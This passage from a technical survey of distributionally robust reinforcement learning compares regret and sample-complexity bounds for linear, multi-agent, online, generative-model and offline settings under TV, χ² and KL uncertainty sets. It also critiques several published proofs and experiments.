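The bound for OPROVI-TV grows with the number of states and actions, so it is of little use when there are millions of them. Linear models replace the table of transition probabilities with $d$ unknown base distributions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ over next states. Each state-action pair mixes them with known weights $\phi_i(s,a)$, which are non-negative and sum to 1:

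$$P_h(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(\cdot).$$

Data from one state then provide information about others. The uncertainty set puts a total variation ball around each base distribution, so a change in one base distribution affects every state that uses it. This restores some of the connection between states that ordinary rectangular sets lack.

The two-state example fits this format, so learning is still impossible in general. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume a fail state. They improve on DR-LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that Liu and Xu had published earlier that year, whose average shortfall per episode is of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$. Their own algorithm, We-DRIVE-U, has a leading term of

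$$\frac{dH\min(1/\rho,H)}{\sqrt K}$$

when $d\ge H$ and $K$ is very large. It estimates values by regression and gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance. It also recomputes its policy only when the data for some step have become substantially more informative, as measured by a doubling of a determinant. In simulations with 200 episodes, We-DRIVE-U changed its policy about 24 times, while DR-LSVI-UCB did so 200 times. We-DRIVE-U also earned more in most of the altered environments.

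Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt H\min(1/\rho,H)/\sqrt K$ for radii up to 3/4, which is a factor of $\sqrt H$ below the upper bound. They suspect that the upper bound is too high when the radius is about $1/H$, and that the lower bound is too low when the radius does not shrink with $H$.

One serious limitation of the upper bound is an additional term, $d^{15}H^{13}/K$, which vanishes as the number of episodes $K$ grows but is enormous for any realistic $K$. With $d=H=10$, and ignoring constants, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until $K$ reaches $10^{27}$.

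The bound also requires every policy to cover all $d$ directions of the feature space at every step under the nominal dynamics. If all episodes start in the same state, this cannot hold for $d>1$, because a deterministic policy produces only one feature vector at the first step. The simulations used a fixed start, so the theorem does not cover them. Without this requirement, Liu and colleagues have only a bound with a data-dependent sum that they cannot control in general. So for linear models, nobody has yet shown that a fail state alone is enough.

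### Several agents

Lu and colleagues extend OPROVI-TV to a game between a learner and an opponent who wants to minimise the learner's reward and may adapt between episodes. The benchmark is the *robust Nash value*, the highest return the learner can guarantee against every opponent and all dynamics in the set. The lowest robust value must now be zero for every pair of policies, which again holds if there is a fail state.

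The opponent acts without seeing the learner's current action, but the worst-case transition may depend on both actions, so the two cannot be merged into a single adversary. The algorithm therefore solves a small matrix game at each state during planning. With $A$ actions for the learner and $B$ for the opponent, its regret is of order $\min(H,1/\rho)\,HS\sqrt{ABK}$. This bound is weaker than the single-agent bound even when $B=1$, because its proof cannot use the lower estimates that tightened the single-agent bound.

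Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, study games in which each agent has its own rewards, uncertainty set and fail states. Their aim is an equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own robust value by changing only its own policy. For total variation sets, they state a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{\min(H,1/\rho_{\min})\,H^2SK\textstyle\prod_i A_i},$$

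where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest radius of any agent and $A_i$ is the number of actions of agent $i$. The product grows quickly, since five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Farhat and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{K\prod_iA_i}$ that holds even without support shift, so fail states do not remove this cost.

The upper bound needs a correction to the algorithm as printed. One term in the algorithm's bonus is of order $H^2S/\sqrt N$, and summed over training, this term alone would exceed the stated regret. The matching term in OPROVI-TV is of order $H^2S/N$, and if that rate was intended here too, this objection no longer applies.

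### Inventory control

In their July 2026 revision, Lu and colleagues added an application to inventory control. In each period, a shop orders up to $Q$ units and then faces random demand. Its stock can rise to a capacity of $I$ or fall below zero, meaning customers are waiting for goods. If the backlog exceeds a threshold $B$, the model enters a fail state and stays there. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of the period's cost to the maximum cost, so it is never negative. The fail state has a reward of zero.

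The designer wants protection against changes in the demand distribution of up to $\rho$ in total variation distance. Any such change shifts the distribution of the next stock level by at most $\rho$, so Lu and colleagues use the total variation ball around the stock transitions, which contains the result of every allowed demand shift. OPROVI-TV then needs about $\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2(I+B)Q/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the largest possible demand.

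A guarantee over the larger set also holds for demand shifts, but the best policy for the larger set can be a poor choice against them. One example is a single period that starts with no stock and has capacity 4, backlog threshold 2 and radius 0.2. Demand is always 1 in training but could be anything from 0 to 4. Placing an order costs 0.6, holding a unit costs 0.1 and each missing unit costs 1.5, so the maximum cost in the model is 10.

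| Order | Worst case over stock transitions | Worst case over demand shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| 4 units | 0.728 | 0.908 |

With four units in stock, no possible demand can push the shop past its backlog threshold. Under the larger set, the worst case still moves it to the fail state with probability 0.2, the same as after an order of one unit. Extra stock therefore adds holding costs without giving any protection, so the optimal policy orders one unit. Allowing a jump to the fail state from anywhere makes the problem learnable, but here it also removes the reason to hold extra stock, which is the precaution the designer was looking for.

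### Why the argument fails for χ² and KL sets

Under total variation, moving a given amount of probability to a fail state adds no more to the divergence than moving it anywhere else. Under χ² and KL, the added divergence rises with the ratio of new to nominal probability, so the most harmful change spreads the added probability over all the low-value states.

| Next state | Value | Nominal | TV | χ² | KL |
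|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail state | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.217 |
| Setback | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| Good state | 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.607 |

Only the fail state gains probability under total variation. Under the other two measures, the setback also becomes more likely, and the agent's next action may matter after it. Such increases can compound over many steps.

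Adding a fail state that no nominal transition reaches makes the chain from the previous section satisfy both conditions. The chain is still exactly as hard to learn with χ² and KL sets, because sets of finite radius exclude any jump to the new state. With a plain total variation set, the worst-case dynamics would send the agent to the fail state instead of keeping it on the chain, and the final choice would hardly matter.

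Farhat et al. do not assume fail states for KL sets, but their regret bound has the same factor of $e^{2H^2}/P_{\min}$ under the square root as ORVIT's. He et al. instead assume that the important states are reached often enough in the nominal environment.

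## What can be learned when the nominal environment reaches every important state?

A fail state makes learning possible because the worst case sends the agent to a state where its actions don't matter, but this works only for total variation (TV). He et al. instead assume that the supremal visitation ratio $C_{vr}$, the largest ratio of worst-case to nominal visitation probability, grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under this assumption, their algorithm ORBIT has regret of order $\sqrt K$ for TV, χ² and KL uncertainty sets.

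### How ORBIT works

ORBIT follows the same cycle as ORVIT and OPROVI-TV, but it keeps only an upper estimate of each robust value. From its counts of past visits, it estimates the nominal transition probabilities $\hat P$ and the average rewards $\hat r$. Planning backwards, it then applies the robust Bellman equation, adds a bonus $b$ and caps the result at the largest reward still available:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{\hat r_h(s,a)+\inf_{p\in\mathcal U_\rho(\hat P_h(s,a))}\sum_{s'}p(s')\hat V_{h+1}(s')+b_h(s,a),\;H-h+1\Big\}.$$

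The learner follows the actions with the highest estimates for one episode, updates the counts and plans again.

For TV sets, the bonus after $n$ trials is

$$b=2H\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\,\iota}{n}}+\frac1K,\qquad \iota=\ln\frac{12\,SAH^2K^2}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ sets the permitted probability of failure. This is very cautious. In the six-state example with 1,000 episodes and $\delta=0.1$, an action that the learner has tried in every episode still has a bonus of about 8, although no return can exceed 3. The learner would have no basis for preferring one action to another, so the experiments use a much smaller bonus.

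The bonus formula does not contain $C_{vr}$, so the learner can run ORBIT without knowing this ratio, which affects only how long learning takes.

### How the ratio enters the proof

With high probability, the bonuses keep every estimate at or above the true optimal robust value. The regret in an episode is then at most the gap between the estimated value of the learner's policy and its actual robust value. At each step, this gap is at most twice the bonus plus the next step's gap, averaged under the policy's worst-case dynamics. Adding up over the steps and episodes gives

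$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\le\;2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s q_h^{k}(s)\;b_h^k\big(s,\pi_h^k(s)\big).$$

The weights $q$ are worst-case visitation probabilities, but the bonuses shrink at a rate set by the nominal probabilities $d$. To handle this mismatch, He et al. treat state-action pairs with little data separately from the rest.

A state-action pair counts as having little data at a given step until its nominal visitation probabilities, summed over past episodes, reach about $4\ln(SAHK/\delta)$. The nominal probabilities in this phase therefore total about $SAH$ over all pairs and steps, ignoring logarithms. Since $q\le C_{vr}\,d$, the worst-case visitation probabilities over the same phase total at most about $C_{vr}SAH$.

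Once a pair has more data, its count $n$ is very likely to be at least a quarter of the expected number. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum \frac{q}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum q}\;\sqrt{\sum\frac{q}{n}}\;\le\;\sqrt{KH}\;\sqrt{C_{vr}\sum\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first sum equals $KH$ because the probabilities at each step add up to 1. The last sum grows logarithmically with $K$ for each pair because each expected visit also increases $n$. The total is about $\sqrt{C_{vr}SAH^2K}$, and multiplying it by the scale of the bonus gives the regret bound.

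### The bounds, and where they match

The leading terms, up to logarithmic factors, are as follows, where $P_{\min}$ is again the lower bound on positive nominal transition probabilities.

| Set | Robust regret after $K$ episodes | Episodes for an error of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | $\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AH^4K}$ | $C_{vr}S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| χ² | $(1+\sqrt\rho)\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AH^4K}$ | $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2C_{vr}S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
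| KL | $\big(1+\frac{H\sqrt S}{\rho P_{\min}}\big)\sqrt{C_{vr}SAH^2K}$ | $\big(1+\frac{H\sqrt S}{\rho P_{\min}}\big)^2C_{vr}SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

These bounds match the lower bound of He and colleagues, $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$, only in their dependence on the ratio $C_{vr}$ and the number of episodes $K$. The lower bound has no factors of $S$, $A$, $H$, $\rho$ or $P_{\min}$.

The upper bounds are certainly too high in some of these factors. At a radius of zero, the ratio is 1 and the TV bound becomes $S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is $S^2H$ times the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. For the six-state example with $\beta=0.01$ and an error of 0.05, the TV bound is about 7 billion episodes before constants and logarithms, while trying each action often enough to find the right one would take about 14,000 episodes.

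Part of the excess comes from a finite grid that the TV proof uses to approximate all the value functions that could arise during learning. The grid adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the regret bound. It is unnecessary because the proof already uses an inequality that bounds the total error in the estimated probabilities, and this inequality holds for all value functions at once. Without the grid, the TV bound falls to $\sqrt{C_{vr}S^2AH^4K}$.

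### An average can replace the largest ratio

The largest ratio may come from a state that the worst case hardly ever reaches. Splitting the terms differently before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum\frac{q}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum\frac{q^2}{d}}\;\sqrt{\sum\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The rest of the proof goes through as before, with $C_{vr}$ replaced by

$$\bar C=\max_{\pi,h}\sum_s\frac{q_h^\pi(s)^2}{d_h^\pi(s)}.$$

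This is the average of $q/d$ over the states that a policy visits in the worst case. It cannot exceed $C_{vr}$, and in the six-state example with $\beta=0.01$ it is about 22 instead of 103.

The difference matters most for χ² sets. The compounding argument used for the chain shows that $\bar C\le(1+\rho)^{H-1}$ for every χ² problem. ORBIT's regret is therefore at most of order

$$(1+\sqrt\rho)\,\sqrt{(1+\rho)^{H-1}\,S^3AH^4K},$$

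without any assumption about visits. If the radius is at most $1/H$, the exponential factor stays below $e\approx2.7$. So the claim that χ² sets avoid the bottleneck is correct for radii of this size, although the chain shows that it fails for larger ones.

A finite $\bar C$ is sufficient for learning, but even this condition is not necessary. Like $C_{vr}$, $\bar C$ is infinite in the warehouse and can be infinite in problems with fail states, although a learner can succeed in both.

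### The extra condition for KL sets

For KL sets, He and colleagues assume that every nominal transition is either impossible or has a probability above $P_{\min}$. Every finite problem has such a $P_{\min}$, so the assumption alone doesn't rule any out. But the regret bound grows in proportion to $1/P_{\min}$, and the learner must be given $P_{\min}$ because it appears in the bonus.

The condition is there because a KL worst case can greatly magnify an error in a small probability. Suppose that an action leads to a worthless state with probability 0.001. After 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that the learner has never seen this happen. Its estimated probability is then zero, and a KL set around the estimate excludes the transition. With a radius of 0.1, however, the worst case around the true probability is 0.037, so an estimation error of 0.001 becomes an error of 0.037 in the worst-case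 probability. Under a χ² set of the same radius, that error would be 0.011.

Like ORVIT's KL bound, this one also goes to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero, which must be a weakness of the proof.

### Charging the adversary instead of limiting it

He and colleagues also study a *regularised* robust Markov decision process, where the adversary may choose any dynamics but pays for deviating from the nominal ones. The value of a policy is

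$$V_h^{\pi,\lambda}(s)=\inf_{\tilde P}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H}r_t(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,D\big(\tilde P_t,P_t\big)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big],$$

where $D$ is one of the three distances between the altered and nominal next-state distributions. The number $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of distance (He and colleagues write it as β). A higher charge makes deviation less attractive, so a small $\lambda$ gives more protection, whereas in an uncertainty set a *large* radius does.

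Under total variation, moving probability from a state with value $V(s')$ to the worst state pays off only if the values differ by more than $\lambda$. The worst-case future value therefore has a simple form:

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\Big[\min\big(V(s'),\;\min_{x}V(x)+\lambda\big)\Big].$$

At the cart's last decision with $\lambda=0.8$, the adversary incurs a penalty of 0.8 per unit of probability it moves. The fast lane is worth 1, which is more than the penalty, so the adversary moves all of the fast lane's probability to "stuck". Including the penalty, hurrying is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.54. The slow lane is worth only 0.6, so the adversary doesn't change the outcome of careful driving, which is therefore the better choice. When $\lambda$ is above 0.9, hurrying becomes better again.

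An uncertainty set limits the adversary to the same radius at every state and action, whereas the regularised version applies the same penalty weight $\lambda$ everywhere. A given $\lambda$ may lead to a large deviation at one state-action pair and none at another, so no single $\lambda$ reproduces a given radius throughout a problem.

| Distance | Regret bound for the regularised version |
|---|---|
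| TV | $\sqrt{C_{vr}S^2AH^4K}$ |
| χ² | $\big(1+\frac H\lambda\big)\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AH^4K}$ |
| KL | $\big(1+\lambda e^{H/\lambda}\sqrt S\big)\sqrt{C_{vr}SAH^2K}$ |

The ratio now refers to the dynamics the adversary chooses when it is penalized. The lower bound is again of order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$, so the bottleneck remains.

The TV bound is smaller than the published bound for TV uncertainty sets by a factor of $\sqrt S$. He et al. attribute this to the simpler formula, but the advantage disappears when an unnecessary grid is removed from the proof of the published bound. The χ² bound is larger than its published counterpart by a factor of about $H$ for a fixed penalty. The KL bound replaces the dependence on $P_{\min}$ with an exponential factor, $e^{H/\lambda}$, which is about $10^{108}$ for $H=25$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the values used in one of the experiments.

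The regularised version is easier to compute. For TV and KL, the worst-case value has a closed form, so the learner does not have to search for the best dual variable at every state and action. In the experiments, χ² uncertainty sets took the most computing time.

### What the experiments test

Besides the six-state example, He and colleagues tested ORBIT on a small simulated problem and on Frozen Lake. For each, they trained for 1,000 episodes, averaged the return over 500 test runs in each altered environment and repeated the experiment 20 times. For comparison, they trained a non-robust learner by setting the TV charge to 10,000, high enough that the adversary never deviates.

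They replaced the theoretical bonus with a tuned constant divided by $\sqrt K$. If $K$ is the number of episodes, as elsewhere in the paper, this bonus is the same for every action, so it can't direct exploration. $K$ may be a misprint for the visit count.

The simulated problem has three steps, five states and five actions, numbered 0 to 4. From the start state, action $a$ leads with probability $0.5-a/10$ to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, with probability 0.1 to a worthless state, and otherwise to an intermediate state. Action $a$ also gives an immediate reward of $a/20$. The test environments move a fraction $x$ of the good state's probability to the worthless state, at the first step only. He and colleagues varied $x$ from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.05.

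The problem is small enough to solve by hand. The best nominal policy starts with action 0 and earns $1.112-x$. The robust policies should start with action 4, which relies less on the good state, and earn $0.624-0.2x$.

| Fraction moved | Start with action 0 | Start with action 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

This agrees with the reported result that all the robust policies beat the non-robust one once the fraction exceeded 0.6. Below that point, robustness lowered the return, by 44% when the dynamics did not change.

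None of these test environments is the worst case. The TV learner used a radius of 0.5, which allows changes at every step. Under the plain definition of total variation, the learner's worst-case return is 0.28, compared with 0.42 in the harshest test. Exploration is also easy in this experiment, because the learner reaches the good, worthless and intermediate states often enough to learn about them within 1,000 episodes.

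In Frozen Lake, an episode lasts 25 steps and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent is at the goal at the end. During training, the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to one side. In the test environments, with a probability between 0 and 0.3, it moves as if it had chosen the opposite direction. The robust policies did better than the non-robust one in most cases.

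The theory does not explain this result. The agent usually can't move backwards during training, so a χ² or KL set of any finite radius excludes the test environments. The TV set, with a radius of 0.15, covers them only up to a reversal probability of about 0.17. It is also unclear how He and colleagues chose the radius, the charge and the bonus. If they compared settings in the altered environments, they used information that a learner with only nominal data would not have.

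### From tables to general functions

ORBIT needs repeated visits to the same state, so it can't handle problems with continuous states. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh and colleagues propose RFL-φ (Robust Fitted Learning, where φ stands for the choice of distance). This algorithm replaces the table with a class of candidate value functions, such as neural networks.

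The learner keeps every candidate value function $f$ whose value at each step in the data is close to the reward plus the worst-case future value that $f$ assigns to the next step. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted return from the start state, follows the corresponding policy for an episode and uses the new data to rule out more candidates. It also fits a second function that gives the dual variables for all states and actions, so it doesn't have to solve a separate problem for each state-action pair.

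The regret bound depends on how the *robust Bellman error* of the candidates behaves:

$$\xi_f(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\Big[r_h(s,a)+\inf_{p\in\mathcal U_\rho(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big].$$

This error is zero everywhere for the true optimal robust values. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ be the distributions over states and actions that earlier policies produce at step $h$ in the nominal environment. A new distribution $\mu$ is *independent* of them at scale $\varepsilon$ if some candidate satisfies

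$$\big|\mathbb E_\mu[\xi_f]\big|\;>\;\varepsilon+\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[\xi_f]^2}.$$

The new policy exposes an error that was much less visible in the earlier data. The *robust Bellman–Eluder dimension* measures how many times new data can reveal such an error. It is the length of the longest sequence of distributions, over all steps $h$, in which each distribution is independent of those before it at some scale above $\varepsilon$.

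For dimension $D$, the stated regret bound is of order $\sqrt{DH^2B^2K}$, plus a term for errors in the dual function. The factor $B$ depends on the distance and is $H(1+\sqrt\rho)$ for χ² sets. Ghosh and colleagues assume that applying the robust Bellman equation to any function in the candidate class gives another function in the class. They also assume *shared support*, meaning that the worst case uses only transitions that can occur in training. They describe the shared-support assumption as no loss of generality, although it excludes the two-state impossibility example.

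### Does the RFL-φ proof need the visitation ratio?

The dimension counts surprises in nominal data, so it can be small even if the learner has no information about a state that matters in the worst case. The proof would have to account for this. Ghosh and colleagues express the difference between a candidate's predicted value and the value its policy achieves as a sum of robust Bellman errors. They derive this identity under worst-case dynamics, but when they apply it to the regret, they average the same errors under *nominal* dynamics without a factor to correct for the change.

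In the 20-step chain with a χ² radius of 1, a candidate can be correct everywhere except in the last state, where it assigns a value of 1 to the worse action. The true robust value of that action is 0.4, so the robust Bellman error is 0.6. The candidate's policy chooses this action and loses 0.2 compared with the best policy. But the agent reaches the last state in only about one in a million nominal episodes, so the average error under nominal dynamics is about 0.0000006. The proof fails here because it requires this average to be at least as large as the regret of 0.2.

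The learner would also keep this candidate until it first reached the last state, since no earlier data contradict it. The proof therefore needs a limit on the visitation mismatch, or another condition that plays the same role.

The error affects the comparison with ORBIT. Ghosh and colleagues state that, for χ² sets in the tabular setting, RFL-φ needs about $H^5(1+\sqrt\rho)^2S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, a bound that does not include a visitation ratio. For a 100-step chain with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about $7\times10^{15}$ episodes, but the first visit to the last state takes about $10^{30}$ episodes on average.

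The KL bound has another problem. Its factor $B$ is $H\rho$, so the number of samples the bound requires shrinks to zero as the radius $\rho$ does, but even ordinary reinforcement learning needs data.

The TV result is easier to defend. It assumes fail states, so ordinary states are never more likely in the worst case than in training. A corrected proof could probably use this to bound worst-case errors by nominal errors without a large factor.

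The experiments use the TV version on CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. Ghosh and colleagues trained the agent for 500 episodes with three random seeds, then tested it with random actions, weaker pushes and different pole lengths. With pole lengths between 25% and 200% of the original, the robust agent's return stayed near 500, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480.

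However, the agent in this test did not use the algorithm from the theorem. It explored by taking random actions and learned from stored transitions, without keeping a set of plausible candidates. The reported settings also differed between types of disturbance, which suggests that test results influenced the choice of settings. The experiment is evidence that robust value estimates can help a neural network cope with changed dynamics, but not that the regret bound is correct.

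### Can a practitioner estimate the ratio in advance?

Computing the ratio directly requires the nominal and worst-case visitation probabilities of every policy. The worst-case dynamics depend on the robust values, which depend on the nominal transitions the learner has not yet discovered. Before training, a practitioner can therefore at best find an upper bound on the ratio.

One such bound can be computed without knowing the worst case. Suppose that, under the nominal dynamics, every policy reaches every state with probability at least $d_{\min}$ at each step where the state can occur under either kind of dynamics. Then the ratio is at most $1/d_{\min}$, because no worst-case probability exceeds 1. The condition is demanding because one policy that avoids some state makes the bound infinite.

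For χ² sets, the bound $\bar C\le(1+\rho)^{H-1}$ depends only on the radius and the episode length. In a 25-step episode, the bound is about 3 for a radius of 0.05 but about 17,000 for a radius of 0.5, which He and colleagues used in Frozen Lake. The true average may be far lower, but a designer who can accept the smaller radius knows in advance that the mismatch will be mild.

During training, the learner can estimate the ratio for its current policy by computing the worst-case dynamics from its estimated model. This works for states the learner has visited often. If it has never visited a state, the model contains no transitions out of that state and often none into it, so the estimate may miss the states that make the ratio large.

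Outside knowledge can fill part of this gap. If a cart never gets stuck in 1,000 episodes under a fixed policy, the chance of getting stuck at any given step is probably below 0.003. The nominal data can't show how much a wet floor would raise that chance, but an engineer who knows the warehouse might estimate that it could reach 0.3 at some step. The ratio for that policy would then be at least about 100.

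## Can a queryable simulator or a recorded dataset supply the missing data?

A generative model removes the reachability problem because the learner can query any action in any state, including states that no episode would reach.

In the two-state example, no online learner ever sees the bad state, but ten simulator queries of action 0 there identify the better action with probability above 0.9. In the 20-step chain, the two actions in the last state succeed with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. With about 100 queries of each, the difference between their estimated success rates is about twice its standard error. An online learner would need about 200 million episodes to visit the last state 200 times and collect the same amount of data.

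### Which simulators can answer such queries?

Whether a simulator can supply the missing data depends on how much control the user has over its internal state. In a board game or a simple physics model, a few numbers describe the whole state, and the user can set them to any legal values. Other simulators can only save a state they have reached and return to it later. With a physical robot or a hospital patient, the user can neither set the state freely nor restore a saved one.

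Tree-search planning uses saved states. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current state, returning to it after each one.

Saving states is enough for the chain. The learner saves each new state and tries again from there whenever the agent drops into the safe state. If the agent continues with probability ½, each step takes two attempts on average, so the learner reaches the end after about 40 transitions instead of a million episodes. But saving doesn't help in the two-state example, because the nominal dynamics never reach the bad state. The user has to be able to set that state directly.

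An ordinary tree search may still miss rare outcomes, since it samples continuations from the nominal dynamics. A robust search would have to save rare, low-value states when they come up and explore from them. Engineers have probably also tested the simulator least in these states, so its outputs there may be inaccurate. The theory does not account for this error because it treats the simulator's outputs as the nominal dynamics, so the radius of the uncertainty set has to be large enough to cover it.

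### The price of robustness under total variation and χ²

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares how many queries robust and ordinary learning need. The learner queries every state-action pair equally often, estimates the nominal transition probabilities from the counts, and applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. It needs no exploration bonus because every pair has the same amount of data.

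In their discounted setting, ordinary learning needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ queries for an error of $\varepsilon$. For total variation (TV) sets, the number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big(\frac1{1-\gamma},\frac1\rho\Big),$$

and a lower bound matches it up to logarithmic factors for almost all radii. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.3, robust learning takes about 30 times fewer queries than ordinary learning. As with OPROVI-TV, the reason is that the worst case narrows the range of the values. Here, however, the learner needs no fail state, because it can query the lowest-value state like any other.

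For χ² sets, the upper bound is

$$\frac{SA\,(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

At a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so robust learning needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many for $\gamma=0.99$. At other radii the bounds can be far apart. For a radius of 100 and the same $\gamma$, the lower bound is about $10^2\,SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples and the upper bound is about $10^{10}\,SA/\varepsilon^2$. Ordinary learning needs about $10^6\,SA/\varepsilon^2$, which lies between them, so it is unknown which problem needs more samples at this radius.

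Since the upper bound is polynomial, the χ² chain is exponentially hard only because the learner has to reach the last state. Ghosh and colleagues claimed a bound of almost the same form, $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, for *online* learning with χ² sets. If it were true, reaching a state would take almost no extra data.

### Why the distance still matters

A query lets the learner choose the state and action, but the next state still comes from the nominal dynamics. If a harmful next state has nominal probability $p$, the estimate of $p$ after $n$ queries has standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The accuracy of the robust value depends on the error in the highest probability that the uncertainty set allows for this state.

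Under total variation, the worst-case probability is $p+\rho$, so an error in estimating $p$ carries over unchanged. Under χ², it is $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, which rises very steeply with $p$ when $p$ is small, so a small error in $p$ becomes a much larger one. The table shows the standard error of the worst-case probability, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, for a radius of 0.1. It assumes enough queries that the harmful state has come up many times.

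| Nominal probability | TV (and ordinary learning) | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00003 | 0.16 | 14 |

As the harmful state becomes rarer, the error falls to zero under TV, levels off under χ² and grows under KL. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy scales with the square of this error.

This also explains why learning under χ² takes more samples. In ordinary learning, hard problems have a critical transition with a probability of about $1-\gamma$. For such a transition, the χ² error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\rho/(4(1-\gamma))}$. Squaring this gives $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ up to a constant, which is the factor by which the lower bound of Shi and colleagues exceeds the ordinary rate for radii between $1-\gamma$ and 1.

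### Small transition probabilities under KL

Early bounds for KL sets with a generative model contained a factor of $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, or about $10^{43}$ for $\gamma=0.99$. Later work replaced it with a factor of $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal transition probability. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* tightens the bound further. For radii up to 1, the number of queries is at most of order

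$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\Big\{e^{2\rho/P_{\min}},\;1+\frac{2\sqrt\rho}{P_{\min}},\;\frac2{P_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

When the radius is below both $P_{\min}$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, the bracket is at most a constant, so the bound becomes the ordinary one. This fixes a flaw in the KL bounds for ORVIT and ORBIT, which go to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero.

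At larger radii, small probabilities remain costly for every algorithm. A new lower bound for radii between $1-\gamma$ and $\log(1/P_{\min})$ exceeds the ordinary rate by a factor of

$$\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{\rho e^{\rho}}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\rho^2(1-\gamma)}{P_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, $P_{\min}=10^{-6}$ and a radius of 0.1, this factor is 100, while the upper bound allows a factor of about 630,000. So with a generative model, learning with KL sets doesn't require exponentially many samples, but it may still require far more data than ordinary learning.

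Once the radius reaches $\log(1/P_{\min})$, or 13.8 in this example, the problem gets simpler again. The worst-case distribution can then put all its probability on the worst next state that can occur, so the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, not how often they occur. This takes about $SA/P_{\min}$ queries, whatever the target error.

### What a recorded dataset has to cover

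Many developers have only a log of past runs. A *behaviour policy* produced the log under the nominal dynamics, and the learner can't add to it. The learner can generally guarantee a near-optimal robust policy only if the log contains the states that the best robust policy would visit under *worst-case* dynamics.

This is sometimes easier than it sounds, because the behaviour policy need not be the best robust policy. In the warehouse, careful driving is best, but a log of careful driving contains no stuck carts. If the recorded carts instead chose between hurrying and careful driving by coin toss, 15% are stuck at step 2, so the log covers the stuck state well.

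Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, measure coverage for KL sets with the coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{rob}}=\max_{h,s,a,\;\tilde P\in\,\mathcal U_\rho(P)}\;\frac{\min\{d_h^{\star,\tilde P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_h^{\,b}(s,a)}.$$

The numerator contains the probability that the best robust policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ under the altered dynamics $\tilde P$. The denominator is the corresponding probability in the log. The maximum is over all dynamics in the uncertainty set. The cap of $1/S$ keeps very common states from inflating the coefficient. If the log samples every state-action pair equally, as with a generative model, $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at most the number of actions.

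The DRVI-LCB algorithm needs about $SC_{\mathrm{rob}}H^5/(P^\star_{\min}\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ recorded transitions when $\varepsilon$ is small. The minimum in $P^\star_{\min}$ is taken only over transitions that the best robust policy can meet under nominal dynamics. The theorem also requires a minimum number of episodes, which grows as the rarest state-action pair in the log gets rarer, even if that pair is irrelevant to the task. This dependence on the rarest pair seems to be an artefact of the proof.

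Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the largest ratio with an average:

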